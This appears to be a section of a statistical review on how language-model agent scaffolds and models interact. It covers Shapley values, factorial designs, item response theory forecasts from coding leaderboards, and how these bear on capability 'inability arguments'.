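The share of variance attributed to scaffolds depends on which models are compared. Suppose one scaffold beats another by 10 points with every model. If three models average 20%, 50% and 80%, the scaffold accounts for 4% of the variance among the six scores. If the models average 45%, 50% and 55%, the same 10 points account for 60%. This may partly explain why scaffolds seemed unimportant in Corral, where the strongest model averaged more than twice the score of either of the others.

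The share of variance attributed to scaffolds also depends on which other sources of variance are included. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes to scaffolds 0.3% of the variance in whether individual coding attempts succeed. Most of that variance comes from the tasks and from chance. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) leaves out those two sources and attributes to scaffolds 14% of the variance in coding agents' overall ability.

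Averages can also hide differences between models, because gains for one can cancel losses for another. In Corral, structured tool calling added about 7 points on average, but Claude and GPT-4o each lost a little while GPT-OSS-120B gained 28 points. Someone who had seen only the first two models' results in both scaffolds would have expected a small loss for GPT-OSS-120B too, and would have forecast a score of about 1% instead of 32%.

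An average effect is therefore a poor guide to how wide the safety margin in an inability argument should be. Davidson and colleagues recommended such a margin and cited a rule that Anthropic adopted in 2023. Under that rule, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least 10% of the time, and it reached the threshold for concern if it passed half of the tasks. Corral's tasks are harmless, but the rule can be tried on them by treating each of the 17 sets as one task. GPT-OSS-120B passes 2 sets in ReAct, far below the threshold. With the same tools but structured tool calling, it passes 10, which is above the threshold.

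## Thirty-two combinations of five agent components

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 16 more tasks in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, but the two scaffolds differ in so many ways that we can't tell which difference was responsible. To find out which parts of a scaffold matter, a tester has to switch them on and off separately. Liu (2026) did this in *More Is Not Always Better*, testing all 32 combinations of five common components.

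### Ways to credit a component

The usual method is ablation, which measures a component's contribution as the number of points the full system loses without it. Another method adds one component to the bare system and measures the gain. Each method requires testing only six configurations for five components, but the two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 5% of tasks with neither of two components, 5% with either one alone, and 60% with both. Removing either component from the full system lowers the success rate by 55 percentage points, so each contributes 55 points as measured by ablation. These contributions add up to 110 points, twice the actual gain from adding both. Adding either component to the bare system gains nothing, so each contributes 0 points as measured by one-at-a-time addition.

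A factorial design tests combinations of components instead of changing one at a time. A full factorial tests all of them, which takes 2ⁿ configurations for n components that are either on or off. From the complete set of scores, a tester can calculate each component's Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages the component's contribution over every order in which the components could be added. For component i:

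φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other components, including the empty set. |S| is the number of components in S, and v(S) is the system's score with only those components turned on. The fraction is the share of the n! orderings of the components in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Two components can be added in two orders. In the example, each component adds nothing if it comes first and 55 points if it comes second, so its Shapley value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 55 = 27.5. The two values sum to the system's total gain, as Shapley values always do.

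However, a very different agent can have the same Shapley values:

| Components | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Shapley value of each | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful only together | 5% | 5% | 5% | 60% | 27.5 | 55 |
| Useful separately | 5% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 60% | 27.5 | 0 |

The interaction term in the last column is the score with both components, minus the scores with each one alone, plus the score with neither. For the first agent that is 60 − 5 − 5 + 5 = 55. This is four times the residual that Zhang and colleagues call the interaction, because it is measured from the bare system instead of from averages. For a group of three or more components, the term is the gain left after subtracting the terms for every smaller group within it.

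Real agents show the same pattern. *CO-GRAFT* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching, before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. In each run, either the old or the new version of a model filled each of four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query, and giving the final answer. The study tested all 16 combinations on the same 1,000 questions.

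Using the trained version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, only for reasoning raised the score by 0.1 points, and using it only for decisions lowered the score by 2.5. Adding these effects predicts a loss of 2.4 points when it does both, but the score rose by 6.4, so the interaction term is 8.8. Repeating a run changes the score by only about one point. The Shapley values were 10.3 for reasoning and 5.8 for decisions, which could easily be misread as showing that each skill is useful on its own. In another model, the gains from trained reasoning and trained answering overlapped. They were 11.0 and 13.8 points separately but only 15.9 together.

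### Liu's experiment

Each of Liu's five components is a short block of text in the prompt. The tool block describes commands for searching, looking up a keyword and submitting an answer. The other four are instructions to the agent: to give a strategy before each action (planning), to keep track of confirmed facts and missing information (memory), to state evidence and gaps at every step (structured reasoning), and to assess whether the last step helped (reflection). The memory component, for example, is not a database, and more elaborate versions of these components might behave differently.

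Liu ran all 32 subsets with Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and on 100 school maths problems from GSM8K. Liu also ran all 32 on HotpotQA with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, and ran selected configurations with two small Qwen models and Claude Haiku 4.5. The study covered 118 configurations and more than 32,000 attempts, with at most four steps per question.

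HotpotQA scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how many words the agent's answer shares with the correct one. Most configurations ran with a single seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Liu repeated 16 of the 8B configurations with ten seeds, and these results for HotpotQA are much the most reliable:

| Configuration | 8B, one seed | 8B, ten seeds | 70B, one seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.284 | 0.233 | 0.369 |
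| Tools, reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 | 0.441 |
| Tools, reasoning, reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 | 0.441 |
| Planning, tools, reasoning, reflection | 0.254 | 0.170 | 0.434 |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.177 | 0.372 |

With the 8B model, tools alone scored higher than all five components together in eight of the ten seeds. Adding reflection to tools lowered the 8B model's average score by 0.040 but raised the 70B model's score by 0.072. Assuming the same loss for the 70B model would have led to a forecast of 0.329 for tools with reflection, but the actual score was 0.441. The 70B results come from one seed, so chance may account for part of the difference.

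The best subset also depended on the task. On GSM8K, the 8B model solved 22% of the problems with tools alone, 43% with tools, reasoning and reflection, and 24% with all five. On HotpotQA, the extra components barely changed Claude Haiku 4.5's score, which was 0.396 with tools alone and 0.398 with all five.

Liu emphasises that in every setting some smaller subset matched or beat the full system. Chance alone would often produce this result, since the best of many noisy scores usually exceeds any particular one. The ten-seed comparison is better evidence, and it still favours tools alone when the original seed is left out, though the difference is then barely significant (p = 0.046).

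A tester making an inability argument might assume that the agent with the most components is the most capable. On GSM8K, a tester who assumed this would have recorded a score of 24% for a model that could reach 43% with two components removed.

### What the 92% figure measures

Liu also fitted a main-effects model, which applies the additive rule in points, to the 32 HotpotQA scores of the 8B model. It explained 92% of the variance, and still explained 87% when Liu predicted each configuration's score from the other 31. Adding a term for every pair of components raised the first figure to 94% but lowered the second to 75%. Liu concludes that interference between components is predictable from their individual effects, so practitioners can assess each component independently.

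Tools account for most of that 92%. Every configuration with tools scored at least 0.142, and every configuration without them scored less than 0.1. Whether the tools are on alone explains 86% of the variance with the 8B model and over 97% with the 70B model. Liu acknowledges that configurations without the tool block score badly partly because it contains the command for submitting an answer, so part of the gap is unrelated to searching. GPT-OSS-120B's formatting errors in Corral were a similar problem.

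A developer choosing a scaffold for this task would include the tools, so the model needs to predict differences among the 16 configurations that have them. In a fit to those 16 alone, main effects explain only about 37% of the variance. The largest interaction, between reasoning and reflection, explains another 26%. Averaged over configurations with and without planning and memory, the scores were 0.212 with neither reasoning nor reflection, 0.189 with reasoning alone, 0.180 with reflection alone, and 0.237 with both.

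But these are one-seed scores, and much of what looks like interaction may be noise. For the configurations without planning or memory, the interaction term between reasoning and reflection is 0.126 with one seed and 0.045 with ten. Liu published ten-seed averages for 11 configurations with tools, which makes it possible to test three ways of forecasting them from the one-seed data:

| Forecast of the ten-seed average | Average error |
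|---|---|
| The configuration's own one-seed score | 0.034 |
| Main-effects model fitted to all 32 one-seed scores | 0.020 |
| The same 0.204 for every configuration with tools | 0.021 |

The main-effects model predicted a configuration's score better than a single direct measurement did, because fitting the model averages out some of the noise. But it was hardly better than giving every configuration the average score for agents with tools, so the estimated effects of the other four components added almost no accuracy.

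Noise also complicates Liu's test of diminishing returns, the idea that a component should help a set of components no more than it helps any smaller set within it. The 32 scores allow 325 such comparisons, and 183 of them (56%) violated this rule, but about half would do so if effects simply added and the scores were noisy. Liu recognises this and relies instead on the ratio between the two gains, which had a median of 0.52 where diminishing returns would require at least 1. But if both gains were pure noise, the ratio would also fall below 1 about three-quarters of the time.

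Liu's example of a component that changes from harmful to helpful is also unreliable. With one seed, adding structured reasoning to tools lowered the score by 0.068, but adding it to planning, tools and reflection raised the score by 0.094, to 0.254. That four-component combination averaged only 0.170 over ten seeds, so luck probably explains much of the rise.

Liu also warns against greedy selection, which adds the most helpful component at each step and stops when nothing helps. Liu says it would stop at tools alone on GSM8K and miss the best subset. Liu's table contradicts this, because adding reflection to tools raises accuracy from 22% to 33%, and then adding reasoning raises it to 43%. Greedy selection also finds the top score with both Llama models on HotpotQA. It would fail on the agent in the earlier example, whose two components help only when both are present, but Liu's data contain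 no clear case like that.

Even a well-measured effect may apply only to one way of writing the component. When Liu reworded the prompts in three styles, tools alone beat the full set in all three, but the rankings of six configurations had correlations of only 0.14 to 0.49 between styles. Reordering the blocks also changed results, by as much as 62% for planning and tools.

### Replacing a component instead of removing it

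Some components can't be switched off, because an agent with no way to act will fail every task. CapaBench, a benchmark introduced in *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), replaces them instead. Its agent has four modules (planning, reasoning, action and reflection), which all run on Llama3-8B by default. The benchmark tests all 16 combinations of keeping each module on Llama3-8B or switching it to another model, then calculates a Shapley value for each replacement. The paper reports results for nine models on more than 1,500 tasks.

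CapaBench's value for planning measures the effect of letting a different model do the planning, while Liu's measures the effect of having a planning prompt at all. *Agents that Matter* (2026) compared both approaches in teams of agents. Removing an agent reduced success in 91% of cases, in some by more than 60 points. Replacing its model usually had little effect, with a median change of 1.2 points in either direction. A module can therefore be indispensable and still have a Shapley value near zero in CapaBench, if the replacement model is no better at the job than the default.

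Yang and colleagues claim that modules with high Shapley values consistently lead to predictable gains when combined. To support this, they picked modules from different models by their Shapley values and ran the resulting mixture. The claim implies a forecast, which is the default agent's score plus the highest Shapley value for each of the four modules:

| Task | Best single model | Mixture | Forecast for mixture |
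|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 38% | 43% | 63% |
| Navigation planning | 72% | 74% | 79% |
| Ticket ordering | 63% | 67% | 96% |
| Maths | 87% | 84% | 96% |
| Theorem proving | 85% | 87% | 87% |
| Operating system | 61% | 61% | 65% |
| Robot cooperation | 93% | 93% | 93% |

The mixture beat the best single model on four tasks, tied on two and lost on one. High Shapley values were therefore fairly useful for choosing modules. They were much less useful for predicting the resulting score, which fell 20 points short of the forecast in shopping and 29 points short in ticket ordering. The forecast was accurate in robot cooperation because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest value for every module, so the mixture was Claude alone. In theorem proving, Claude had the highest value for three of the four modules.

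Picking the highest of nine noisy values makes the forecast too optimistic. The values also come from agents that combine one tested model with Llama3-8B, so they don't measure how two of the stronger models work together. In maths, the four highest values belonged to four different models, and the agent that combined them did worse than one that used Qwen2.5-32B for every module.

The choice of default model also affects how models rank. When Yang and colleagues replaced Llama3-8B with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the default in the robot tasks, 92% of pairs of models kept their order for reasoning but only 58% did for reflection, compared with 50% expected by chance.

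### Components of automatically evolved scaffolds

Some developers now let an AI agent write the scaffold. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-5.4 and a scaffold whose only tool ran commands. Over ten rounds, another agent read the logs, edited the scaffold, and predicted which tasks each edit would fix. The success rate on the 89 programming and system tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0%.

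They then put each evolved component on its own into the original scaffold. "Middleware" here is code that intervenes in the agent's loop, for example to force a final check.

| Scaffold | All tasks | 55 medium tasks | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | 78.2% | 51.7% |
| Memory only | 75.3% | 83.6% | 63.3% |
| Tools only | 73.0% | 87.3% | 46.7% |
| Middleware only | 71.9% | 81.8% | 50.0% |
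| System prompt only | 67.4% | 78.2% | 46.7% |
| All four | 77.0% | 88.2% | 53.3% |

Adding the components' individual effects gives a forecast of 78.5% for the full scaffold, only 1.5 points too high. Lin and colleagues conclude that the components interact, because the three positive gains add up to 11.1 points and the full scaffold gained 7.3. Their sum leaves out the new system prompt, which is also part of the full scaffold and lowered the score by 2.3 points on its own.

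The close match results from larger errors that cancel. On the medium tasks, adding the effects predicts 96%, but the actual figure was 88%. On the four easy tasks, it predicts 38%, but the full scaffold solved them all. On the hard tasks, the sum is about right, but the full scaffold did 10 points worse than memory alone. Lin and colleagues attribute this shortfall to the memory, middleware and prompt all encouraging the agent to check its work, so it used up its turns on repeated checks. Ten points is only three tasks, so the gap could easily change if the test were repeated.

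The editing agent was also poor at foreseeing harm. It predicted only 11% of the tasks that edits broke, about twice the chance rate. Of the tasks it expected an edit to fix, about 34% did get fixed, roughly five times the chance rate.

*Learning from Research* (2026) evolved scaffold modules separately and then combined them, using a Qwen model on 57 tasks. Replacing a skills module that scored 75.4% alone with one that scored 73.7% raised the combination's score from 80.7% to 84.8%. With three runs per task, the two modules' solo scores differ by 3 attempts out of 171, and the combinations' scores by 7. The example shows how easily the modules' ranking could reverse in combination, but the sample is too small to establish that it did.

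An agent system can outperform its baseline even when some of its components lower the score on their own. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added five components to a minimal coding scaffold, first one at a time and then all together. Context compression, which shortens a long history, and general-purpose subagents could each lower the score when added alone. With all five components, the scaffold still scored 7.4 points higher than the minimal version with one model and 6.2 points higher with another.

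Single-component tests can still help simplify a scaffold. *SHarP* (2026) used them to decide which modules to remove, and found that smaller scaffolds could perform about as well with fewer tokens. But measuring how much each component matters takes more data than detecting that it matters. In *YouRA* (2026), removing any one of four components from a research agent clearly lowered its score across 30 matched comparisons, but there wasn't enough data to rank the four losses.

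### Testing only some of the combinations

A full factorial design soon becomes impossible as the number of components grows. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (Baltes and Treude, 2026) counted 185 settings in the documentation of Claude Code. Even if each could only be on or off, there would be 2¹⁸⁵ combinations.

A fractional factorial design tests a carefully chosen part of the full set. The saving comes at a price called aliasing, which means that two different effects produce exactly the same pattern in the chosen runs. Suppose the two components from the first example, A and B, are useful only together, and a third component, C, does nothing. A tester might run four of the eight combinations:

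| Components on | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A | 5% |
| B | 5% |
| C | 5% |
| A, B and C | 60% |

The two runs with C average 32.5% and the two without it average 5%, so C appears to add 27.5 points. A and B each appear to add the same amount. We can't tell from these four runs that C is useless, because its effect is aliased with the interaction between A and B.

A design's resolution describes which effects it aliases in this way. At resolution III, as in the example, the effects of single components are aliased with interactions between pairs. At resolution IV, single-component effects are not aliased with pair interactions, but some pair interactions are aliased with each other. At resolution V, neither kind of aliasing occurs, but pair interactions are aliased with interactions among three components. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019)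 gives the usual justification for accepting aliasing, which is that interactions among many components tend to be smaller than simpler effects.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, used a resolution IV design to test a coding agent that writes input files for a geology simulator. They ran 8 of the 16 combinations of four components: document search, a cheat sheet, a file checker the agent could call, and a compulsory check before it finished. Document search had the clearest effect, lowering the average score by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other components changed it by about 0.01 or less. But the design could not distinguish an interaction between search and the compulsory check from one between the file checker and the cheat sheet.

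They also ran one combination outside the fraction, with every component except document search, because they expected it to be the best. It scored 0.911, against 0.910 for the agent with no components. Their published effects, however, predict a higher score if the compulsory check is dropped too. That combination was already in the fraction and scored highest, at 0.921, though its lead was smaller than the normal variation between runs.

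Baltes and Treude plan a resolution V experiment with five extensions to an open-source coding scaffold, including subagents, a to-do list and a planning mode. They will run 16 of the 32 combinations, assuming that interactions among three or more extensions are negligible.

Liu's scores show what can happen when that assumption fails. In the one-seed data, reasoning and reflection reinforce each other by about 0.08 when the agent has tools and interfere slightly when it doesn't. In a resolution V half of the 32 combinations, this three-component interaction is aliased with the interaction between planning and memory. The planning-memory interaction is +0.02 when estimated from all 32 scores, but −0.03 from the 16 combinations with an even number of components and +0.07 from the other 16. An experimenter would have concluded that planning and memory interfere or that they strongly reinforce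 each other, depending on which half they ran.

Baltes and Treude will repeat their experiment with a second model, which is sensible because interactions between components may differ between models. *EvoUndo* (2026) reports a harmful interaction in a factorial test with gpt-oss-120b but not with a Qwen model, for which the estimate was a gain of 6 points (confidence interval −2 to +17).

Pairwise designs aim only to include every pair of options in at least one run. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes five scaffold components with three versions each, which give 243 possible configurations. Any two components have nine pairs of versions, and the researchers selected 18 configurations in which each pair appears exactly twice. They used the selection to train models on varied scaffolds, but a tester could use it to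 choose which configurations to run. Any three components have 27 combinations of versions, so the 18 configurations omit at least nine of them.

A pairwise design needs few runs even when there are many settings. By a standard result in combinatorics, eleven configurations are enough to include every pair of values for 185 on/off settings. When the claim is that a model can't do a task, testing a combination at all can be more useful than estimating its effect, because a single success would disprove the claim. But a model that can do the task could still fail all eleven runs. It might need three particular settings that never appear together, or the right pair might appear only alongside a component that hurts performance, as planning and memory seem to have done on GSM8K.

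## Predicting untested model and scaffold pairs from coding leaderboards

Nobody can run every model in every scaffold, but developers have submitted hundreds of pairs to public leaderboards. One of these, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks based on real issues in open-source Python projects. An agent solves a task if its code change passes the project's hidden tests. The leaderboard's maintainers publish which tasks each agent solved, and researchers have used these records to forecast how a model would perform in a scaffold it hasn't been tested in.

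### Ability and difficulty

The forecasts rely on item response theory, a family of statistical methods for analysing exams. A student's raw score depends on how hard the questions were, so two students who took different exams are difficult to compare. Item response theory gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, β, on a single scale. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

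P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Ability minus difficulty equals the log-odds of success, so both are measured in logits. An agent has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, a 73% chance if the task is one logit easier, and a 27% chance if it is one logit harder. Software estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of successes and failures.

Adding a gain in logits to each task can give quite a different prediction from adding it to the overall score. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, with difficulties of −2 and 2 logits. An agent with an ability of 0 has an 88% chance on the first and a 12% chance on the second, for an average of 50%. Raising its ability by 2 logits increases those chances to 98% and 50%, for an average of 74%. Adding the same 2 logits to the overall score of 50% would predict 88%.

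### Adding a scaffold's ability to a model's

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, split an agent's ability into one part for its language model and another for its scaffold:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β_task))

Suppose model A has an ability of 1.0 in scaffold X and 1.5 in scaffold Y, so switching from X to Y adds half a logit. If model B has an ability of 2.0 in X, the formula predicts 2.5 for B in Y, even if nobody has run that pair. A real leaderboard has many overlapping comparisons like this one, and fitting the formula gives the values that best match them.

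Ge and colleagues used the results of four coding benchmarks to estimate an ability of 3.66 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −0.71 for Claude Code. Adding the two gives a forecast of 2.95 for the pair. GSO, a benchmark in which agents have to make software run faster, has an average task difficulty of 2.91. The pair would have a 51% chance of success on a task of that difficulty.

The held-out test set contained agents whose model and scaffold each appeared elsewhere in the data, but never together. The accuracy measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

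| Forecast | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Each task's average success rate, whatever the agent | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Model ability plus scaffold ability | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Item response fit that includes the held-out results | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The last row shows roughly the best result that item response theory could achieve with these data. The additive formula closes 80% of the gap between the first and last rows on SWE-bench Verified, and 88% on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

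However, AUC is a weak test of whether abilities add. Much of it comes from knowing which tasks are hard, as the first row shows. It also depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it would be the same if every forecast were one logit too low. AUC barely distinguishes even very different formulas for combining the abilities of a model and its scaffold. When Ge and colleagues compared formulas on randomly held-out results from SWE-bench Verified, the sum of the two abilities had an AUC of 0.939, while using only the higher or only the lower gave 0.937.

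They nevertheless conclude that ability decomposes into independent parts "without pairwise interaction terms". Their main evidence is that the additive formula predicted held-out results almost as well as a standard fit that gives every agent its own ability. Its AUC was only 0.001 lower on SWE-bench Verified, and not measurably lower on Terminal-Bench 2.0. But 46 of the 72 scaffolds in their combined data occur only once. The fit can set such a scaffold's ability to whatever value matches its one run, so any interaction in that run is counted as part of the scaffold's ability. They also warn that the independence may not last as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds.

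A scaffold's estimated ability also depends on the benchmarks used to test it. Claude Code ranks 65th of the 72 scaffolds, but that estimate comes entirely from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher in Terminus 2, Goose and two other scaffolds. You couldn't predict from that rank the same model's jump in score with Claude Code on CORE-Bench, where the tasks and the rival scaffolds were different.

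### Testing for a pair effect

*Model or Scaffold?*, by Okan Bulut, splits an agent's ability into a model effect, a scaffold effect, and a pair effect, which is whatever the first two leave unexplained. Bulut treats each kind of effect as drawn from its own normal distribution, estimates the three variances, and divides each by the total to get that kind's share.

| Data | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
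|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 runs where models and scaffolds cross | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 runs where models and scaffolds cross | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The shares in the first row are unreliable because 93 of the 111 models on SWE-bench Verified appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds contain only one model. Suppose an agent is one logit better than average, and neither its model nor its scaffold appears in any other agent. Its result can't show how much of that logit comes from the model, the scaffold or the pair. The fit divides the logit in proportion to the variances it has already estimated, giving about 0.53 to the model, 0.38 to the scaffold and 0.09 to the pair, but many other splits would fit the result equally well.

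To find the part of the leaderboard where the effects can be separated, Bulut repeatedly removed runs whose model appeared in only one scaffold or whose scaffold contained only one model. This left a core of 35 runs, with 10 models and 10 scaffolds. The shares in this core are better supported but still imprecise, with 95% intervals of 54% to 93% for the model, 2% to 39% for the scaffold, and 2% to 14% for the pair. The full leaderboard's 38% share for scaffolds is therefore unsupported, but the core doesn't rule it out.

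The variance of the pair effects is about the same in the core (0.31) as on the full leaderboard (0.29). The pair's share is smaller in the core because the variance among models triples, from 1.66 to 5.11. Shares depend on which models are in the data, as they did in Corral, so the pair effect's size in logits is more useful for forecasting.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a better source for the shares because most agents attempt each task five times and 29 of its 55 models appear in more than one scaffold. The intervals are therefore narrower, at 82% to 93% for the model, 4% to 14% for the scaffold and 2% to 6% for the pair. The benchmark's developers also ran many models in one reference scaffold, Terminus 2. Bulut estimated the models' abilities from the other scaffolds alone, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the abilities measured in Terminus 2.

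Removing the pair effect gives the formula Ge and colleagues used, so comparing the fits with and without it tests whether abilities simply add. The data clearly reject this on both benchmarks. In the SWE-bench core, the evidence for pair effects (p < 0.001) is much stronger than the evidence that some scaffolds are better than others across models (p = 0.11).

A statistically clear pair effect may not be a real interaction, because it also includes chance and any differences that the labels don't show, such as a newer version of a scaffold or more attempts. Errors in the records can inflate it too. Bulut found two runs whose files marked all or most tasks as unsolved even though their reported scores were 70% and 53%. Leaving those two runs in the data raised the variance of the pair effects from 0.29 to 1.67.

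### How far off the forecasts are

Bulut also held out runs, predicted their overall scores from the remaining data, and measured the errors in percentage points, which are easier to interpret than AUC. The table shows the average error for pairs whose model and scaffold had both appeared in other runs. On SWE-bench Verified, the average covers 36 pairs that never occurred in the data used for the forecast. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it covers 102 runs, whose pairs may also have occurred in that data.

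| Forecast | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Item response fit | 7.4 points | 4.1 points |
| Average of the same model's other runs | 7.2 points | 4.9 points |
| Adding raw rates | 13.7 points | 12.1 points |
| Average of all runs | 19.3 points | 18.4 points |

The item response fit is clearly more accurate than the overall average, but most of the improvement comes from knowing which model is used. Averaging the same model's results in other scaffolds was slightly more accurate than the fit on SWE-bench Verified and slightly less accurate on Terminal-Bench 2.0. A developer who wants only a rough forecast could therefore ignore the scaffold and lose very little accuracy.

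Adding raw rates means adding the model's average score to the scaffold's and subtracting the overall average. It does badly partly because it can count a model's strength twice. Suppose the overall average is 53%, a model averages 70%, and a scaffold also averages 70% because people have mostly used it with strong models. The rule then predicts 87%, even if the scaffold contributes nothing. A fitted additive rule would adjust for which models each scaffold was used with. The poor result for raw rates is therefore not good evidence that effects add in logits rather than in percentage points.

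The item response fit also gives a 95% interval for each forecast of an agent's ability. For unseen pairs, these intervals contained the true value 94% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 93% of the time on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but they are wide. On the full SWE-bench leaderboard, the pair effects have a standard deviation of 0.54 logits, so about 95% of them should lie within 1.06 logits of zero. If the formula predicts a 30% chance of success on a task, the log-odds are −0.85, and adding or subtracting 1.06 gives a range of −1.91 to 0.21. The actual chance could therefore be anywhere from about 13% to 55%.

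That range assumes we know the model's ability, the scaffold's ability and the task's difficulty exactly, but in practice we only estimate them. When Ge and colleagues forecast the abilities of 30 held-out pairs on SWE-bench Verified, the average error was 0.79 logits. An error of that size would change a predicted 30% to 16% or 49%.

More tasks would do little to narrow the range. Bulut simulated 160 leaderboards with known effects. Increasing the number of tasks from 200 to 500 improved forecasts little, while testing more of the possible pairs did help. Forecast accuracy depended mostly on the size of the pair effects. When their standard deviation was 0.3 logits, forecasts for unseen pairs missed by about 5 points, and when it was 1.0, they missed by 14 or 15.

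The held-out pairs may also be easier to forecast than pairs in general, because teams choose which model to pair with their scaffold and can tune the two to work together before submitting. Leaderboards contain few examples of what happens when an outsider puts a model into an unsuitable scaffold.

### When scaffolds change places

With an average error of 7 points, the additive formula can still rank two scaffolds in the wrong order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, looked for such cases in 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The leaderboard's top 30 submissions spanned only 8.8 points.

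In nine cases, two models had both run in the same two scaffolds. The interaction in each case is one scaffold's lead over the other with the first model minus its lead with the second. This interaction differed significantly from zero in six of the nine, after correction for multiple tests.

In two cases, the ranking of two scaffolds reversed when the model changed. With GPT-4o, the Agentless scaffold solved more tasks than one from the software company EPAM, but with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the EPAM scaffold solved more. The two leads differed by 75.5 tasks, or 15 percentage points. The ranking of the EPAM scaffold and a third one, AutoCodeRover, reversed in the same way, with a difference of 83 tasks.

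However, the comparison with Agentless depends heavily on which version of the EPAM scaffold we use. The scaffold's score with Claude is the average of three submissions from different dates, which solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. If we use only the weakest, the interaction shrinks from 75.5 tasks to 10.5, and Agentless is ahead with both models. If we use only the strongest, the interaction grows to 126.5. The reversal might have occurred because the EPAM scaffold suits Claude particularly well, or because EPAM improved it after the GPT-4o runs.

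Liu and colleagues also fitted an additive rule in points to a small set of well-connected results, and it explained 98.9% of the variance. This is weaker support for additivity than it appears, because the data were only 20 average scores, for 10 scaffolds and 7 models. With 16 adjustable numbers, the fit would explain about 79% of the variance even in pure noise.

The three studies are less contradictory than their conclusions suggest. Ge and colleagues found that leaving out interactions reduces accuracy only slightly across thousands of individual results. Bulut found that pair effects exist and are typically about half a logit, enough to move a 50% chance of success to 63%. Models usually differ by much more than that, so pair effects rarely change their order. In 15 comparisons of two models run with the same two scaffolds, Bulut found only 2 reversals, both between models with similar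 scores. But many scaffolds differ by only about half a logit, so a pair effect can easily reverse their order. Leaderboard data are therefore more useful for choosing a model than for choosing its scaffold.

Coding may also be a favourable case for prediction. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which includes web browsing, customer service and scientific work. It measured reliability from 0 to 1, where a higher value means that more of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. Across the benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for complete configurations and from 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models.

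The lowest value was for Online Mind2Web, the web-browsing benchmark on which Claude and OpenAI models did better in different scaffolds. According to Hardy and colleagues, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of its model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. By their formula, a limit of 0.153 means that the variance of the pair effects is more than five times the variance among models, compared with about one-sixteenth in the SWE-bench core. The web-browsing estimate is very uncertain because it comes from 13 models and 2 scaffolds, but it is a good reason not to assume that a pair share of 5% applies outside coding.

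They also found evidence that scaffolds change which tasks an agent solves, sometimes without changing its overall score. The formulas used by Ge and colleagues and Bulut cannot represent this, because in them a better scaffold adds the same number of logits on every task. A scaffold with a good search tool might help a lot on a few tasks and not at all on the rest.

### A few tasks instead of a forecast

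If the pair already exists, a short test can be more accurate than any of these forecasts. Adaptive testing keeps the test short by choosing each task based on the results so far. The tester starts with a rough estimate of the agent's ability, gives it a task of about that difficulty, and raises or lowers the estimate depending on whether the agent succeeds. The tester then picks the unused task whose difficulty is closest to the new estimate.

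Tasks whose difficulty is close to the agent's ability are the most informative because their outcomes are the least certain. In the Rasch model, the information from one task is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success. This is 0.25 for a task with a 50% chance and about 0.02 for a task with a 2% chance, so one task of the first kind is as informative as nearly 13 of the second.

Bulut replayed such tests using the recorded results of held-out agents on SWE-bench Verified. After 25 tasks, the estimate of an agent's full score was off by 3.2 points on average. With 25 random tasks, the same statistical method was off by 4.8 points, and the share of those tasks that the agent solved was off by 7.0. The forecasts for unseen pairs, made without running any tasks, were off by 7.4.

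A forecast can still supply the starting estimate for a new pair. Ge and colleagues found that their additive forecast was about as accurate as an estimate from ten random tasks, and that after about 40 tasks the starting estimate no longer mattered. They estimated that an average full run on SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500, or about a dollar a task, so the forecast saves roughly $10 of testing per pair. It is most useful for comparing many possible pairs before anyone builds them.

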